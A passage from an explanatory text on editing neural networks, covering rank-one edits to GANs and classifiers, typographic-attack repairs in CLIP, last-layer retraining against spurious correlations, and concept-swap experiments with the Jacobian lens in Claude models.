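Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / (*k*\* · *C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The change is rank-one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector. That vector depends on the key being edited but not on its new value.

For example, a layer might copy its two inputs unchanged and have stored the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then *C* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). To make *k*\* = (1, 0) produce (0, 1), the formula gives *C*⁻¹*k*\* = (0.67, −0.33) and Λ = (−1.5, 1.5), so the new weights have the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). A simpler edit replaces *C*⁻¹*k*\* with *k*\*, and the new weights then have the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

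| Key | Original output | Output after the edit along *C*⁻¹*k*\* | Output after the edit along *k*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| Squared change for the other two keys | | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Using *C* halves the disturbance by spreading it over both of the other keys. But the smallest disturbance is not always the safest, because the formula measures changes in activations rather than changes in what the car does. The driving network used the simpler edit, which leaves green lights, represented by (0, 1), unchanged. The edit with *C* would turn them into (0.5, 0.5), so "brake" and "go" would tie.

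The formula also changes the outputs for common inputs less than those for rare ones. If the layer had stored the green-light key ten times instead of once, a green light would produce about (0.09, 0.91) after the edit, and the car would go. The edit would then mostly change the output for the key (1, 1).

Real layers include nonlinear steps, so no formula gives Λ exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction *C*⁻¹*k*\* and find Λ by adjusting it repeatedly, as in ordinary training.

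### Hats on horses and reflections without windows

In one image-editing program, a user pastes a hat onto one generated horse and marks the heads of a few others to show where the new rule should apply. The edited network then generates hats on horses of many shapes and poses, although its training pictures contained no horses with hats.

Bau and colleagues edited a church generator to replace domes with spires. Across 10,000 pictures, the edit correctly changed 92% of the dome pixels, compared with 41% for fine-tuning, or further training of all the network's weights on the same examples. The edit also changed the rest of each picture far less, scoring 0.02 on a measure of visual difference, against 0.36 for fine-tuning. When the edit replaced domes with trees instead, it correctly changed only 49% of the dome pixels. For smiles, fine-tuning raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4%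 to 85.8%, slightly more than the edit, which raised it to 84.4%. But fine-tuning changed the rest of the face ten times as much.

The church generator sometimes drew text like the watermarks on stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, it drew 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 neurons most closely associated with this text removed all the middle watermarks but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 neurons still left 4 and began to alter the rest of the picture. A rank-one edit, which changes how the network responds to a single direction, removed all 90 with little other change, so one direction captured the watermarks better than a group of neurons did.

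Another edit reversed one effect of a visual cue without removing the cue. A network that generates kitchen images had learned to pair bright windows with reflections on shiny tables, so adding a window also added a reflection. Bau and colleagues took 15 pairs of images that differed only in their windows and trained a rank-one change to swap the bright reflections for dim ones. Afterwards, adding windows reduced the reflections, though the windows still appeared.

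Some edits changed only part of what a concept affects. When the researchers removed glasses from generated faces, most of the glasses disappeared, but the side arms and lens distortion remained in some pictures.

### Teaching a classifier that snow is road

The same edit can change how a classifier labels real photographs. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) used it on a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, which were rare in its training data.

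The researchers took one photograph of a police van and covered the road with a snow texture. They recorded the snowy version's activations just before a chosen layer as keys, and the original's activations just after that layer as values. A rank-one edit, which did not use the label "police van", then made the layer respond to the snowy road as it had to the ordinary one.

The edited network was tested on real photographs of seven other classes in snow, including fire trucks, school buses and traffic lights. There were about 20 photographs of each class, except for traffic lights, which had only nine. The edit reduced errors in several of these classes, while fine-tuning on the same altered photograph did not help. This is good evidence that the edit changed how the network treats snowy roads in general, not just in photographs of police vans.

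After the edit, accuracy on 246 ImageNet photographs containing snow fell only from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three photographs. If the network now treated all snow as road, it might be expected to fail on more of the photographs where snow is a useful clue. There are at least two possible explanations for the small drop, and the accuracy figure can't distinguish between them. The network may recognise a ski slope from several cues, as the scene-recognition network did when researchers switched off its snow detectors. Or the edit may have changed how the network treats snowy roads much more than how it treats other kinds of snow.

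### Making the word "iPod" blank

Santurkar and colleagues also used the edit to stop CLIP from classifying objects by the words attached to them. They photographed six household objects, such as a mug and a wine bottle, on their own, with blank paper attached, and with paper reading "iPod" attached. CLIP recognised the objects with blank paper but classified those with the word as iPods, so the writing caused the mistakes.

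To repair the model, they pasted the typed word "iPod" onto a photograph of a can opener and made a second copy with a white patch over the word. They then edited one layer to process the image with the word like the one with the patch. This corrected every mistake on the six objects, even though the test photographs had handwritten labels and none showed a can opener. An edit based on a photograph of a teapot with a handwritten label worked equally well.

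After the edit, CLIP could still recognise ordinary photographs of iPods, so the written word and the device must have produced activations different enough for the edit to change the response to the word with little effect on the response to the device. This is encouraging because some of CLIP's neurons respond to both the picture and the name of a thing, which could have made the two hard to separate. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected most of the mistakes, but it made the network associate "iPod" with teapots, the class in the training photograph, and reduced its accuracy on real iPods. The test photographs carried only the word "iPod", so the experiment doesn't show that the edited network would ignore other written words, such as "pizza".

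### Wooden wheels and other synthetic tests

Because these real-world tests were small, Santurkar and colleagues built a larger one by altering existing photographs automatically. One program found a concept such as "wheel" in the photographs and another changed its texture, for example to wood. The researchers then edited VGG and ResNet classifiers with three or ten pairs of original and altered photographs from a single class, such as cars, and tested them on other classes, such as scooters. They counted only photographs that the network had classified correctly before the alteration:

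share of errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / (errors before the edit)

A negative score means the edit caused more errors than it fixed. With three pairs, editing often reduced errors in the other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped with new photographs of the class used for training, but in the other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed.

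Without the rank-one restriction, edits to the same layer were much less effective for both the edited class and the others, probably because the layer could then fit the few examples without learning a general rule.

Santurkar and colleagues tested a concept only if altering it reduced accuracy by at least 15% in at least three classes, and they excluded cases where the concept was essential to the class, such as "dog" for a poodle. These rules are sensible for testing repairs, but the results don't show what happens when a concept is central to some answers and incidental to others.

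### Did the researchers find where snow is stored?

The researchers tried these edits at several layers and chose the layer that worked best on a validation set containing 30% of the altered photographs. They reported results on the other 70%, so the performance figures are fair. But the success of the edits does not show that "snow" is located in the chosen layer, because the network may first represent snow, or represent it most clearly, in a different one.

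For the real photographs of snow and of "iPod" labels, Santurkar and colleagues used settings that had worked well in the synthetic tests. In both cases they edited the last layer they considered. Editing later layers generally gave better results, perhaps because fewer layers remained that could undo the edit. All the layers before the edited one still represented snow as they had originally.

In some networks, activations can also bypass the edited layer. VGG16 passes information from each layer only to the next, but a ResNet has skip connections, which carry activations past a block of one or more layers and add them back to the block's output. The copy that bypasses the block could weaken or cancel an edit made inside it, much as a second copy of "red" can keep the driving network braking. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last layer of each block and included the skip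 connection in the output they were trying to match.

The original method for GANs matches keys and values only where the concept appears, such as on the snowy road. Santurkar and colleagues found that matching them over the entire picture worked better, and did this for both real-world repairs. They suggest that the rest of the picture acts as a constraint, because the edited layer also has to reproduce its original outputs there. The snow may also affect activations outside its own area, since each position in a late layer receives information from a large part of the picture.

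### Retraining only the last layer

Researchers can also change only the readout. This works if the network already represents the right cue but gives too much weight to a misleading one. Suppose a network scores "waterbird" using two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each 1 if it suggests a waterbird and −1 if it suggests a landbird:

score = 1 × (bird) + 2 ×

For a waterbird on land, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the network outputs "landbird". Changing the background's weight to 0 raises the score to 1, so the network correctly outputs "waterbird".

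Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether real networks are like this. They used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of the dataset and recorded the accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background. They then tested the same networks on birds against a plain grey background.

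| Training pictures | Worst accuracy on land and water backgrounds | Worst accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network whose training pictures included no mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds well when the background was removed. It represented the birds almost as well as a network trained without misleading backgrounds, although it relied heavily on the background when there was one. All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have helped them recognise birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other data without this pretraining. They also found that a network's score for a picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the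 background alone, as in the two-number example.

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a network, using a small set of pictures in which every combination of label and visual cue is equally common. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the skin photographs used for training, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, while none of the malignant ones did. To test the missing combination, they added patches to photographs of malignant lesions.

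| Pictures | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Malignant lesion, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant lesion with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign lesion, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign lesion with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

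On Waterbirds, retraining greatly improved accuracy on the worst group and slightly reduced it on the groups with matching backgrounds. On the skin images, the retrained network detected more malignant lesions but wrongly flagged many more benign ones without a patch, and its average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. It was also much more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than without one, so it had not learned to ignore patches, possibly because the researchers had pasted patches onto malignant lesions in the retraining set too. The pasting may have left traces that the network could use.

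Le and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons. Some responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and retraining could keep one kind and discard the other. A third group responded to the patch when one was present and to the lesion otherwise. When a patch is present, such a neuron carries little information about the lesion, and no readout weight can recover what is missing. Le and colleagues warn that their maps of what each neuron responds to may be inaccurate, and that their findings may not extend to other data.

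A readout change also fails if training never produced a good representation of the right cue. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the object to be classified, which was harder to recognise, in the bottom half. When the top digit matched the correct answer in every training picture, the networks relied on it completely and got every picture wrong in the group where they did worst. A newly trained readout could still recover the bottom object well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but could recover much less if it was a car or a truck. When the top digit was misleading in only 1% of the training pictures, the networks learned the cars and trucks too.

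### Changing one class at a time

More recent work has tried to edit the representation of a whole class. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, define a class vector as the change that training makes to the average activations for a class, measured just before the readout:

class vector = (average after training) − (average before training)

To remove the effect of snow on buses, for example, they subtract the class vector for ordinary buses from the one for snowy buses, then take the result away from the activations for a snowy bus. Suppose the averages are as follows:

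| Pictures | Before training | After training | Class vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy buses | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Ordinary buses | (0.5, 0.1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.1) |

The difference between the class vectors is (0, 2.6). Subtracting this from (2, 3) gives (2, 0.4), which is close to an ordinary bus. The remaining 0.4 is the effect snow already had before training.

The edit can be temporary or lasting. In the temporary version, a program adds the vector while the network runs, but only if the activations are similar enough to the class being edited. In the lasting version, Kim and Do train a small part of the network to produce the shifted activations itself. They tested both versions on three vision transformers, using snowy vehicles and objects labelled "iPod", and compared both with a method they credit to Santurkar and colleagues, which trains the network to match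 each altered picture to the desired representation.

| Test and network | No edit | Matching each picture | Class vector, temporary | Class vector, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 72.0% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Snow, ViT-B/32 | 53.4% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Snow, ViT-L/14 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| "iPod" label, ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 97.7% | 88.9% | 98.9% |
| "iPod" label, ViT-B/32 | 76.7% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
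| "iPod" label, ViT-L/14 | 38.9% | 87.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

All three methods helped considerably, but the lasting class vectors were often only slightly better than matching each picture. The snow test had 20 pictures in each of seven classes, including the pictures used as training examples, and accuracy varied widely between classes. For the label test, Kim and Do made 15 variants of the pictures in each of six classes, so many of the test pictures were closely related.

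The results for ViT-B/16 also suggest that the edit did more than remove the effect of the word. Before the edit, this network recognised only 75.0% of objects without labels, so an edit that only made it ignore the writing should reach about 75% on labelled objects. The lasting edit reached 98.9%. A likely reason is that it trains the network towards a separate target for each class, which can also improve recognition of the objects themselves.

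Class vectors can also replace one answer with another. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Kim and Do redirected one digit to another by adding the difference between their class vectors, and the other digits kept their accuracy. They also removed a class by subtracting its vector. On traffic signs, this reduced accuracy on the chosen sign from 99.6% to 0%, while accuracy on the other signs fell only from 99.2% to 98.6%. On textures, accuracy on the chosen class was still 13.5% after removal.

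Kim and Do attribute this independence to neural collapse, in which the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average towards the end of training, and the averages spread out evenly. Moving one class then has little effect on the others. This makes classes easier to redirect than cues such as snow or wheels, which many classes share. Redirecting a class is also close to relabelling the network's answer, because the edit comes just before the readout.

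The same vectors can be used to attack a network without changing its weights. Kim and Do adjusted the pixels of a patch until the activations it produced matched the difference between two class vectors. The patch covered 0.8% of a picture, and adding it made the network give the attacker's chosen answer in 99.8% of cases.

### Switching off the heads that read

An edit for the word "iPod" has to be repeated for every other word that might mislead CLIP. A more general repair would stop written text from reaching the part of the network that identifies objects. The *Dyslexify* defence does this by switching off attention heads that carry text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster way to find these heads.

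CLIP's vision transformers divide a picture into patches and collect information from them in a summary vector called the class token. To find out whether a head brings text into this summary, Liu and colleagues add words to 1,280 ImageNet photographs, so that they know which patches contain text. They then choose many random directions in the head's output and calculate, for each patch, how much paying more attention to it would increase the output along that direction:

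effect of a patch = attention × (patch's content − head's current output)

Both quantities in the brackets are measured along the chosen direction. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text, whose content is 2, and a patch without text, whose content is 0. The head's output is then 1. The effect of the text patch is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and that of the other patch is 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. Liu and colleagues set negative effects to 0 and calculate the share that comes from text, which is 100% here. They average this share over all directions and photographs, then select the heads that score well above the others in the same layer.

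The random directions don't require names or a trained dictionary. A single direction may have no meaning, but a head that mostly carries information about text will tend to score highly on many of them. The search takes less than a minute and covers only the last fifth of the network's layers.

The repair makes the class token in each selected head attend only to itself, so the head no longer takes in information from the patches. Liu and colleagues varied how many heads they changed in one large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, and tested it on photographs of objects with misleading labels.

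| Heads changed | Correct object | Answer matches the label | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 42.0% | Not given |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Changing four heads removed about a third of the mistakes caused by labels, and changing 15 removed nearly two thirds. Changing 24 instead of 15 made little difference. Text reading is therefore concentrated in few enough heads to disrupt, but it doesn't depend on a single head, and some information from the text reaches the answer by other routes.

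Across five CLIP models and four sets of pictures, the method was 6.1 percentage points more accurate on average than *Dyslexify* when both used the same small set of photographs to find the heads. *Dyslexify*'s published results, obtained with more data, are closer to the new method's. On the test with real labelled objects, for example, *Dyslexify* averaged 68.5%, compared with 71.7% for the new method. The repair reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 1%, but recognising ordinary objects seldom requires reading, so this doesn't show whether CLIP could still read a shop sign.

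The repair helped much less in larger systems that connect an image network to a language model to answer questions about pictures. Liu and colleagues tested seven such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families on pictures with misleading text. Accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points, including a rise from 70.11% to 71.69% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These language models usually receive all the patches instead of a single summary, so the researchers had to use a different repair, setting the selected heads' outputs to zero. The text may still have reached the language model through the patches, or through heads in earlier layers that the search did not cover.

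## Does a language model use one representation of a concept for many outputs?

In the driving network, one swap changes "brake", "go" and the dashboard warning together. A language model can use a concept for many more outputs. After a mention of France, it may have to produce the country's capital, its currency, its continent or the name of a French author. One swap should change all these outputs if they depend on the same representation, but it won't change any that depend on a separate copy.

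### From Texas to California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. To find out, the researchers built a replacement model, which uses 30 million learned features in place of the original neurons, and traced which features influenced which. They found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut that skipped Texas.

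They then tested the path in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the sentence, the model answered "Sacramento".

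The mechanism that turns a state into its capital therefore still works when California features from a different sentence replace the Texas features. When the new place was not a US state, the researchers had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

Researchers can also change the operation and keep the word. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the same study, reports that when they replaced "antonym" with "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large".

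These examples come from the roughly one quarter of tested prompts for which the method gave the researchers satisfying insight. The Texas swap changed the model's answer about the state's capital, but the researchers tested only that output, so it doesn't show whether the same features would change the model's answer about the governor or largest city.

### The average effect of an activation on later words

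In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the same swap to many different outputs. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Moving the activations slightly along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model.

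Suppose that raising one activation by 0.1 raises the later score of "spider" by 0.3 in a text about webs and by 0.1 in a text about films. The slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. The lens uses an average like this for every activation in a layer, because the slope in a single text depends partly on how that text uses the concept. The average reflects the model's general tendency to put the concept into words.

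A table of slopes from one set of numbers to another is called a Jacobian. The averaged table for a layer is

*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the residual stream at that layer and at token position *t*, and *z*(*t*′) is the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts. The model's own final weights, *W*, turn the end of the residual stream into a score for every token, so each row of *WJ* is the direction for one token. To read the activation *h* at some position, the researchers calculate

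scores = *W* × norm(*Jh*)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies the final weights directly. It reads late layers well but gives mostly meaningless lists for earlier ones. The Jacobian lens works on some of these earlier layers, but it finds little that is readable in the first third of the model. Those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read them.

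### Swapping a spider for an ant

To exchange two concepts, the researchers calculate how much of each lens vector an activation contains, then swap the two amounts. If the columns of *V* are the two vectors, then

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

patched *h* = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

Here *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, which finds the two amounts that best account for *h*, and σ swaps them. Any part of *h* perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

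Suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (2, 0, 5). The activation contains 2 of "spider" and none of "ant", so *c* = (2, 0). The swap removes 2 of "spider" and adds 2 of "ant", giving (1.2, 1.6, 5). The calculation has to treat the two vectors together because they overlap, so measuring the original activation along "ant" alone would give 1.2 even though it contains none of "ant".

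Gurnee and colleagues applied this swap to the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but they found it in the middle layers with the lens. The swap changed the model's answer from "8" to "6".

Researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to the one that fits the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used directions from the logit lens succeeded less often.

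The model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs. The researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which this swap and the spider swap took effect. The spider swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. If the spider vector worked only because it contained part of the answer, "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

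*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public assessment that Anthropic requested, considers whether a model could complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" without settling on France as a step. The model might instead combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris. The reviewer thinks this unlikely because, in the layers between the two steps, swapping the intermediate concept works better than swapping the answer. But for some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, the two swaps were about equally effective, so swapping the intermediate concept is weaker evidence of a separate step for those prompts.

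A lens vector can also affect words other than the one it represents. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. Swapping the "fight" vector for the "light" vector changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

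### One France for three questions

The most direct test of whether outputs share a representation is to make the same swap for different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's direction for France with its direction for China in sentences about the country's capital, main language and continent. The model gave China's capital, language and continent, so all three outputs depend on the same direction.

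The full experiment used four kinds of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. For each kind, the researchers chose four concepts and wrote four sentence patterns, each about a different fact. Each concept could be swapped for any of the other three, giving 12 swaps per pattern and 192 trials across the 16 patterns. The new concept's answer ranked first in 76 trials, or 40%. When the researchers doubled the amounts of the vectors they removed and added, it ranked first in 101, or 53%. Doubling does more than exchange the amounts of the two concepts, so the 40% result is the fairer measure of whether one concept can replace another.

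The success rate varied widely by category. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never succeeded. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded, and swaps between animals rarely did. In most failures, the model still gave the correct answer for the original concept and ranked the answer for the new concept lower.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's lens vector was only weakly active before the swap, because exchanging two amounts does little if both are close to zero. For the number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers somewhere else, or that it may use directions that don't match those for the number words. Numbers do sometimes appear in the lens, as when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

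The model's weights also suggest that many parts can read these vectors. In the middle layers, an MLP block amplifies a typical lens vector about ten times as much as a random direction, but amplifies the output directions of individual neurons in the previous layer no more than random ones. The reviewer's explanation is that a model processing "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which of them will be relevant. If many circuits may write or read "basketball", a common direction means that each pair of circuits doesn't need its own code. A concept that only one circuit writes and only one other reads doesn't need the common direction, so the model may store it elsewhere.

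### French in the answers, Spanish in the text

The clearest evidence against a single representation for all outputs comes from a concept that the model uses in several ways at once. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by different tasks. They swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at every token of the question.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
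|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

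Across eight passages, the answers to the first four tasks changed on nearly every trial, while the answers to the last two were largely unaffected. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all the tasks, so the lens alone could not have shown which outputs depended on it.

The swap did not change the passage, so the model could still get the language from it. The model could also do this when it named the language, but its answer matched the swapped vector. The model therefore uses one representation to answer several questions about the language, and relies on a different source of the same information when it writes in that language.

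The driving network can reproduce this pattern if it has two copies of "red" and the dashboard reads one while the brake reads the other. If a researcher swaps only the dashboard's copy for "green", the dashboard reports a green light while the car brakes for a red one. Similarly, a researcher who tested the edited language model only by asking it questions would conclude that it now treated the passage as French, even though its continuation of the passage would show that it did not.

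Another experiment tested line lengths. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks in about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. The researchers replaced every count in the forties in this record with the corresponding one in the sixties. The model's answer changed from "46" to "65" when they asked for the length of a line, and from "F" to "S" when they asked for the first letter of that number, but the line breaks did not move.

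In the lens, numbers were almost absent while the model was only continuing the text, but they appeared when a question required the count. So the model can use information without putting it into the shared format, then put it there when a task needs it. The failure of the number-word swaps is consistent with this, because a swap in the shared format cannot change a calculation that happens elsewhere.

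Removing the shared format also affected some tasks much more than others. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was likely to produce next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that need an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The model also did much better on arithmetic problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

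### A small part of the concept vector

A swap that changes an answer may involve only a small part of what the model represents about the concept. To measure how large that part is, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" each concept and recorded the residual stream just before its reply. They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, then rebuilt as much of the resulting vector as they could from 16 lens vectors. The rebuilt part had a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance (its squared length), or about a quarter of its length.

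The researchers then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped its choice for another. The new choice reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the small part of the concept vectors, compared with 5% when they swapped only the much larger remainder and 88% when they used the original lens vectors. All the changes were the same size, so size doesn't explain the remainder's weaker effect. That effect disappeared completely when the researchers held the lens coordinates at their original values, which means that even the few successes went through the shared format.

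The difference was smaller for unstated reasoning steps. Across 90 prompts, swapping the part built from lens vectors changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens coordinates fixed.

The other 93% or so of a concept vector could still matter for outputs that these experiments did not measure. Some of it tracks properties of the text that the lens vectors do not track. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The lens score for "python" rose by several standard deviations. They also used a classifier for real Python code, from which they had removed the lens directions. Its output hardly changed in this test, although it changed strongly when the model read real Python code. They found the same difference for verb tense, parts of speech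 and capital letters, using 24 examples of each property.

Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense classifier by six standard deviations, but the word "past" remained far down the lens's list. A direction found with a classifier may therefore represent information about the text itself, whereas the lens finds what the model can say about the text. Both could reasonably be labelled "past tense", but editing one would not necessarily change the other.

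Even a single word's lens vectors can have different effects in different layers. In one experiment, the model was given a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. After the researchers removed the "France" vector from the earlier middle layers, the model could still name the implied country. But when asked to name a country the sentence did not describe, its probability of wrongly saying "France" rose about fivefold. Removing the vector from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. The model apparently needs the earlier vectors to avoid the word and the later ones to say it.

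### A concept in two languages

If a model has a shared representation of a concept, prompts in different languages should mostly activate that same representation. Lindsey and colleagues found that some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are shared across languages, as was the Golden Gate Bridge feature in an earlier Claude model.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The model gave the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they replaced the vectors for these English words with the vectors for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The lens also showed the word "Chinese", so the model seems to represent what to say separately from which language to say it in.

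The reviewer is less sure that the model works in English. The vectors for a word and its translation probably overlap, differing mainly by a component for the language, so an edit to the English vector would also change the Chinese one. English tokens may also have longer output vectors, which would give them more extreme scores and more places at the top of the list. These are doubts about whether the representation is English, and if the vectors overlap, the two languages still share part of it.

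Not every representation is shared across outputs. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the representation of the assistant persona, the character a chatbot presents to its users, depends on the language. The study uses the Jacobian lens to find which words a direction in activation space makes the model more likely to produce.

### What the lens misses

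The lens has one vector per token, but many words consist of several tokens, so it can show "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". For names such as Tchaikovsky, swapping the vectors for the first fragment doesn't change the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried making vectors another way. They collected short passages that each lead up to a particular word, averaged the activations just before it, and adjusted the result to separate that word from about 12,700 others. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the new vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". These vectors worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the original lens was much less successful on longer ones. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from the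 lens rather than from the model lacking a shared representation.

A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether eight is the number of legs or the number of spiders. Swapping one word for another doesn't show how the model represents such relations, if it does.

The reviewer expects the lens to include some noise because it averages effects over unrelated texts. The noise matters more for editing than for reading, since an edit adds a vector's errors to the activations along with the concept. Removing an imperfect vector can also leave part of the concept behind. This may be another reason some single-strength swaps fail.

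### Tests outside Anthropic

Anthropic researchers developed the lens and tested it mainly on the company's own models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic also invited some of the outside assessments, and it collected several of these in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that their commentary followed several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and that the work changed partly in response to their questions. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory that inspired the study. The theory holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once.

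The reviewer's test on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced the core claims, and it is stronger evidence because it used a model from another company. The reviewer finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results convincing but is less confident about the finer details, some of which may have other explanations or may not apply to other models.

Anthropic's researchers also published their code and test prompts, so others can check the method. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Neuronpedia's developers found that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and have to cover fewer layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Running the lens on many models doesn't show that they all share concepts across outputs to the same extent, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether smaller models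 have an equally rich shared format.

### Does a picture reach the same representation as a word?

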